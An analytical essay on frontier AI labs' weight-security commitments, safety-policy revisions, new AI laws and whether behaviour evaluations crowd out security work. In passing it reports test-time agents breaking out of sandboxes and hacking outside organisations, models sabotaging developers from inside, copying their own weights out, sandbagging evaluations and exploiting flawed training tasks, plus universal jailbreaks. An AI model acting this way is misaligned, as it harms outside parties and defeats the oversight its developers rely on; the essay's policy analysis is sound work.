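Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can track what it has promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the full security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

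For such a model, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who attack many targets. The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. It required Anthropic to restrict access to the weights, check the software it installed, watch for intruders, plan independent audits, and document how it would protect weights on other companies' computers.

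The policy was just as specific about evaluations. Anthropic had to consider running a full round of tests after six months of accumulated improvements, or when a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, partly because someone who stole the weights could remove that training.

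Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided both whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its security was good enough. The policy required Anthropic to share audit findings with management. Anthropic had published plans for 17 kinds of security control in October 2024, including fake model weights to reveal intruders, but it called these plans non-binding.

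### The exclusion of some insiders

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the standard by excluding all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. About a week after the change, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections.

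Anthropic called the change minor for two reasons. It thought the danger from weapons would come from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thought a model that could automate research was dangerous mainly because it might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

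Critics replied that a stolen model could also spread widely, as LLaMA did after it leaked. They added that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own employees may not be able to stop criminals either. The LiteLLM attacker, for example, used two engineers' stolen tokens. This second objection is serious because the standard still covered organised criminals.

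The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. That is possible, but Anthropic may have had stricter temporary measures in place. Outsiders can't judge how much difference the exclusion made because they don't know how many employees it covered.

### Are cloud providers' staff insiders?

The same exclusion became important again in November 2025, when Habryka (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to steal the weights, those staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The ASL-3 standard covers corporate spies, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

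Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but said he could not discuss particular partners. In a later message, he said that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with Habryka's concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover this scenario. He read "insiders" as including partner companies' staff with authorised access, citing a definition from the American agency CISA. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

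Habryka thought this stretched the word too far. None of the five to 15 people he had asked thought it natural to count a data centre's employees as Anthropic's insiders. He estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky disputed that so many people at partner companies had authorised access. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against those who could reach the machines without authorisation.

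Another participant noted that Amazon designed its Nitro servers to prevent its own staff from reading customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic recommended safeguards that most data centres did not yet use.

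Habryka saw only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think attempting the theft he described was worth the risk within a year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. The bigger problem is that informed readers could not agree on whom the standard covered. Even if they had, they would have had to take Anthropic's word that it met the standard, because Clinton could not give details.

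### Version 3 and its weaker commitments

Karnofsky said during the dispute that the policy probably contained too much specific detail. Three months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed much of that detail. The old policy had required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to have at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing weights. The new one recommends roughly SL4 on RAND's scale for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

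Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development. This resembles Kunreuther and Heal's model, in which a company gains less from protecting itself when others don't. The comparison is imperfect, because better security at Anthropic would make its weights harder to steal whatever its rivals did.

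Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April 2026. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument.

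Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this approach. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering both evaluation results and security. It must get an outside review only if a report omits important information and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one.

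Anthropic's policy requires the outside reviewers to have significant expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities and propensities. Anthropic may divide a report among specialists, but the policy does not require expertise in security. A reviewer who is well qualified to find a misleading test could therefore be poorly qualified to find a misconfigured server.

Anthropic has also loosened its rules on testing. In October 2024, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before developing models at the level below. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for releasing a model it classed as risky without meeting requirements it had promised earlier.

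### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have security controls that include restricted access, a secure software supply chain and independent audits. OpenAI also promised to halt further development of any model with Critical capability until it had written a security standard for such models.

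The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's scale, which makes its goals easier to compare with outside standards. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.

The other two companies have a threshold for hacking. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has none, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what hackers could do with it. Anthropic can still strengthen security for such a model, but its policy doesn't make a hacking test the trigger.

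### When a test decides how much security a model gets

In these frameworks, an evaluation can lead to more security work rather than crowd it out. A worrying result gives the security team a deadline and a reason to ask for money. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework estimated that meeting its security standard would take 5–10% of the company's employees. But this makes security depend on whether the test is timely and correct.

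Suppose a model crosses a threshold the day after a round of tests, through improvements too small to trigger an early retest. Under Version 2.2, the next round might start six months later and take about a month. For those seven months, the weights could have only ASL-2 protection, which is meant to stop most opportunistic thieves. If someone copied the weights in the fourth month, raising the security level in the seventh would be too late to prevent the theft.

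Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the extra time had produced better tests and the delay had posed minimal risk. A short delay matters little if security is already strong, but it could matter a great deal for a model whose abilities have just increased sharply.

A test run on schedule can still miss a dangerous ability, because the testers prompted the model badly or it performed below its ability. Version 2.2 partly allowed for this by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. But in February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating research was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

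Version 2.2 also covered models that crossed a threshold before their security was ready. Anthropic could move the weights to an isolated network that met the standard. If no temporary measure worked, it had to delete them. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule.

Preparing for SL5 takes years, so a developer that waits for a test to show that its models need that level of security will start too late, even if the test is prompt and accurate. It has to rely on forecasts of what its models will be able to do. Routine precautions such as revoking exposed keys should not depend on a capability threshold, because they are necessary however capable the model is.

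### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The same article requires them to evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission says the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice "further specifies these requirements". Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties another way.

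The code requires a developer to state which attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The developer must then protect unreleased weights against those attackers and have external reviewers check its security. The code counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. It waives the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, so a capability comparison helps decide whether the commitment applies.

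California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, which must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of protection. Each time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a similar report on how well the developer's security performed.

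| Rule | Date | Security duty | Evaluation duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary with each new frontier model | The state attorney general can sue |
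| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, broadly as in California | Include risk assessment in the framework | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Depends on those standards | Company safety teams, outside auditors and boards |

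The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, within five days. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents, and New York will allow 72 hours. But California's law, SB 53, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it would not require a developer to report that a foreign government had copied its model if nobody was hurt.

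Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could give outsiders a regular check on security, provided that the auditors test the controls as well as read the documents. The AI-specific duties concentrate on model weights and catastrophic risk, so they would have done little for the customers whose conversations leaked from open databases, who depend on ordinary data protection law.

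The White House accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the government is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety" (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That phrase could cover test results, server security, or both. If the minimum standards for internal controls don't cover security, the auditors may concentrate on evaluations, where developers already publish the most.

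The accord also raises the question of who checks the auditors, which Desai (2026) discusses in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has a financial interest in the answer. But Anderson's experience with Common Criteria, under which sellers chose their own assessors, is some reason to take the question seriously.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover tests?

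The EU may be the first to test its security rules on a real case. By September 2026, the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

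Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). So the Commission is treating the sandbox as a security matter, even though developers built it for behaviour evaluations.

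The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or they could slip to January, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

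Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both companies' agents were taking tests. On this reading, the Act could require a developer to secure a finished product but not the sandbox in which it tests the next one.

The exemption fits some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than others. Most ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The Act does cover tests in real-world conditions, but it defines these as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an agent that escaped by accident.

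People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. With that argument, the Commission would not have to show that every sandbox was subject to the Act. But it may be harder to win, because the Commission would have to explain why a duty to assess risk applies to work that the Act otherwise exempts.

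The AI Office also needs enough people to investigate. Before its full powers took effect in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and reserved the right to interview those companies' employees.

### Why security evidence is harder to publish

A developer can usually publish a test score without making the model easier to misuse, but an attacker could learn from a detailed account of a developer's security which defences to expect and where the gaps are. SB 53 therefore lets developers remove information from published documents to protect their cybersecurity, and Anthropic's policy allows redactions for public safety and trade secrets.

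The same problem limits scrutiny inside a company. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 instead requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, because some information important to judging the risk is also highly sensitive. Restricting access makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that the report is wrong.

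Security results also go out of date quickly. A test score for one version of a model usually remains informative while that version is in use, but a company's defences change whenever somebody adds a server, hires a contractor or relaxes a rule, as LiteLLM did in the week of its October attack. An audit in June would therefore be little help in judging whether a key was exposed in July.

These difficulties don't justify publishing nothing. Evaluators already publish the scores from their weapons tests while withholding the most dangerous questions, and developers could handle security similarly. They could name the auditor, the date, the systems examined and the attackers the auditor simulated, and say how many serious faults remained unfixed after 90 days. These details wouldn't reveal where the faults were, but Habryka could have learned from them whether anyone had tested Anthropic's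 cloud providers.

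## Do behaviour evaluations take staff, money or attention from security?

Anthropic's security drive in spring 2026 is the most direct public evidence on this question. The company moved staff to it from product work and model training, and its account doesn't mention taking anyone from evaluations. This suggests product work competed with security for staff more than testing did, at least at Anthropic. Most other evidence is about what people pay attention to, which is a poor guide to how developers use their staff.

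### Who says developers neglect security, and what do they blame?

The complaint predates the incidents of 2026. In 2024, Gladstone AI, a company that advises US federal agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. Its leaders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their work laptops to coffee shops and that some ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. They also passed on a story about a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model had matched the company's own on public leaderboards. That doesn't rule out theft, because a careful thief would keep a stolen model off public leaderboards.

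To protect its sources, Gladstone did not say which company each story came from, so outsiders can't check the stories. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department said the assessment did not represent the government's views.

Edouard Harris partly blamed a belief that China would catch up if American developers took time over "safety and security". In that account, both safety work and security suffer, whereas the crowding-out claim is that safety work takes resources from security.

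After the break-ins of July 2026, most critics blamed human error. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping a model off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures". Techzine blamed the race to build the most powerful models.

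Ram Varadarajan, another security executive quoted by Axios, came closer to blaming evaluations. He argued that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, that environment becomes the weak point. But he objected to how developers ran their tests, and neither he nor the other critics suggested that testing had used up the security team's time or money. Wiz complained in 2025 that futuristic threats get too much attention, which is similar to the crowding-out claim, but did not mention budgets or staff.

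### Where Anthropic found its security staff

In the multitask model, evaluations crowd out security if the two need the same people. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) reported that about 8% of the company's employees worked in "security-adjacent areas", a share the company expected to grow. Anthropic later estimated in its policy that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take 5–10% of employees, so 8% was not obviously too few. But "security-adjacent" is a loose term, and the post gave no comparable figure for evaluations.

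According to the post, the Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing teams built evaluations. The Security, Alignment Science, and Trust and Safety teams developed the ASL-3 standard, which covers both theft and misuse. Only Alignment Science appears in both lists, so most of the people who built evaluations would not otherwise have been securing servers.

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers, staff were running far more AI agents, and engineers were adding new systems quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of model training, to safeguards and security.

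Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer. By then Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data.

If evaluations had been taking the most resources from security, Anthropic would probably have moved staff back from them. But the figure of 150 is limited evidence, because it includes people who worked on reliability and privacy, and Anthropic didn't say how many researchers moved. Anthropic may also have kept its evaluators where they were because it couldn't spare them.

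Checks on model behaviour were falling behind at the same time. Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws that reward a model for cheating. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. If behaviour work had been taking staff, money or attention from security, it should have been better resourced than this.

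Anthropic later admitted a gap in the spring's security effort: "What this work missed was evaluations". It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the summer, Anthropic tried to correct this by building better sandboxes and monitors. It paused its hacking tests while it did so, which means security work displaced evaluations for those weeks.

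### Research funding and outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that it had allocated more than $10 million to "AI security research and evaluations" in nearly three years (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He did not split the total between security research and evaluations, so nearly all of it could have gone to either one.

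Even a breakdown would be little help in judging how well developers protect their servers. Meserole testified that securing advanced AI depends largely on established measures, such as access controls and continuous monitoring. Companies normally pay for these measures from their operating budgets, so the spending wouldn't show up in research grants.

Some of the money for evaluations comes from outside the developers. Irregular, which ran the tests behind Anthropic's July incidents, raised $80 million from investors in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. A developer could not have spent that money on its own security.

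A developer that hires an outside company still has security work to do, because somebody has to check the contractor's sandbox. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the test environments in incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. Having separate staff may prevent competition for engineers, but it may also make it easier for each company to assume that the other has checked the connection.

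### How experts rank security among AI risks

Experts on AI risk might rank security low if evaluations draw attention away from it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' anonymous ratings and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

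The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity of each risk they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", 103 experts said they had relevant knowledge. All the experts could also choose up to three risks as their top concerns.

| Highest average severity | Score out of 5 | Most common top concerns | Share of experts |
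|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Neither list includes security vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence that experts worry more about what models can do than about how developers protect them. The five severity scores are so close that a risk could miss the list by a few hundredths of a point. If every expert had made three choices, the average risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts, and the leading concern was chosen by only about twice that share.

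The categories also overlap. An expert who feared that terrorists would steal a model to build a weapon could reasonably have chosen "weapons and cyberattacks". The survey asked how severe the harm would be, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. A modest risk can still deserve money first if it is easy to remove, for example by revoking a key.

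The experts don't control developers' budgets either, and only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. They also answered before the incidents of 2026, so a new survey might give a different ranking.

"Competitive dynamics", which tied for the highest severity, is the risk that developers racing one another will release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down to secure its weights or restrict dangerous capabilities puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society gets the benefit. They therefore treat both kinds of work as competing with speed.

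### What bug bounties cover

Bug bounties show which faults companies want outsiders to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the published policies of 264 AI companies. It found that 40% paid for reports of flaws and 36% had no public channel for reporting one. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how many of those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of problem.

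| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies consistently welcomed reports of ordinary security failures but often rejected reports of bad model behaviour. Some explained that they couldn't fix a model's behaviour directly, the way they could fix a faulty line of code. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who tries it.

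We would expect the reverse if concern about behaviour had pushed security aside. But companies originally designed bug bounties for security flaws, and eight of them sent AI problems to a separate channel. We also can't tell from a policy how many engineers are available to fix what outsiders report. Piao and colleagues note that they could not observe private bounty programmes or internal testing.

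Differences between types of company are more informative. Only 8% of companies that provide their own models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science platforms. Model providers have the most reason to run behaviour evaluations, so their better result is some evidence against the idea that testing displaces security, although they may have done better because they are larger and attract more attackers.

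Security gets less attention elsewhere. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, found that most schemes for collecting AI incidents do not focus on security. Even specialists in computer security often study the model itself. Of the 359 AI papers from four security conferences that Piao and colleagues examined, more than half concerned attacks on models, such as corrupting their training data. The sample contained only papers about AI, so it can't show whether researchers were neglecting ordinary servers.

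### Four explanations compared

Evaluators face shortages too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, quickly reach its usage limits, and can't finish large evaluations before the model's release. If developers were favouring evaluations over security, they would presumably give evaluators more access.

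The table sets out what each of four explanations predicts and how well the predictions hold up.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations displace security | Security suffers as testing grows, and a security drive takes staff from testing | Outside assessors concentrate on models | Anthropic took staff from products and training; model providers are more likely to accept reports of flaws |
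| Both lose to product speed | Both are short of time, and security improves when product work stops | Evaluators are rushed; Anthropic paused new features to improve security | Anthropic was willing to pause features, so speed doesn't always win |
| Evaluations strengthen the case for security | Evidence of dangerous abilities leads to more protection | Mythos's abilities were one reason for Anthropic's security drive | That drive missed the test environments; OpenAI let a test continue after an alert |
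| The two use different staff and budgets | More work on one leaves the other unchanged | Irregular has its own staff and investors; most of Anthropic's teams were separate in 2024 | Anthropic's Alignment Science team did both; Anthropic moved researchers into security |

The rush to release products fits the evidence best. It explains why Anthropic was short of both security and behaviour checks in the same spring, and why it found the extra staff where it did. There is also direct evidence from a supplier, LiteLLM, which relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes more often. But this explanation is hard to disprove, because almost every AI company is in a hurry and haste can be blamed for almost any lapse.

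There is some evidence that evaluations strengthen security, but it is limited. Safety frameworks can require stronger protection after a worrying test result, and Anthropic said in 2024 that its policy had helped the security team set priorities and motivate changes. For example, the company considered the takeover of an employee's device its greatest risk, so it worked on requiring several people to approve access to weights. But Anthropic credited the policy's threat models and security targets, which a company can write without testing a model. Tying security requirements to test results can also push a company to make the requirements easier to meet, as critics suspected had happened when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard.

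Evaluation and security can compete for staff even when they have separate teams. Anthropic has moved product engineers and researchers into security, and a company could presumably move evaluation staff too, so leaving them where they are is a decision about priorities.

Displacement has the least support of the four, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. Evaluations could draw executives' attention away from security, which staffing figures don't measure. For example, a board that spends its whole meeting on a model's test results has no time to ask about exposed keys.

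Evaluations can also weaken security without taking staff from it. In August 2026, AI companies were debating whether to connect hacking tests to the internet, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A connected test is more realistic but harder to contain. More security engineers would make such a test safer, but the developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a more accurate result.

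### What data would show crowding out?

A simple before-and-after comparison could miss crowding out at a growing company. Suppose Ostrel spends 1,000 hours a month on security before a regulator orders it to run more evaluations, and 1,100 hours afterwards. Security appears to have gained. But a similar company that received no such order goes from 1,000 hours to 1,300 over the same period. The estimated effect of the order is the difference between the two changes:

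(1,100 − 1,000) − (1,300 − 1,000) = −200 hours a month

Ostrel's security work grew, but by 200 hours less than it probably would have without the extra testing. This estimate depends on security work at the two companies otherwise growing at the same rate. Several months of earlier data could help to check that. Researchers would also need the dates of product launches, because a launch can increase testing and take engineers away from security at the same time.

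A team can work long hours on security without making a company safer, so researchers could also record how long each company takes to revoke an exposed key, how many serious faults stay open for more than 90 days, and how often staff check their sandboxes. If security hours fell and these results got worse after a company increased testing, but not at comparable companies, the case for crowding out would be strong.

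It is hard to find a change that affects testing alone, which is what we need to tell whether testing takes resources from security. Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations in October 2024, which might have freed some staff for security. But it published new security plans the same month, so any improvement in security could have come from those. Most of the new AI laws have the same problem because they cover both evaluations and security. An unexpected request from a government evaluator for another round of tests would be more useful, particularly if only some developers received it.

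There are few leading developers, so even good data would leave a wide margin of error. Companies could get evidence sooner from their own incident reviews. When a routine task goes undone, as at LiteLLM, reviewers could record who was responsible for it and what that person was working on instead. If reviews repeatedly found that the person was working to meet an evaluation deadline, that would be direct evidence of crowding out.
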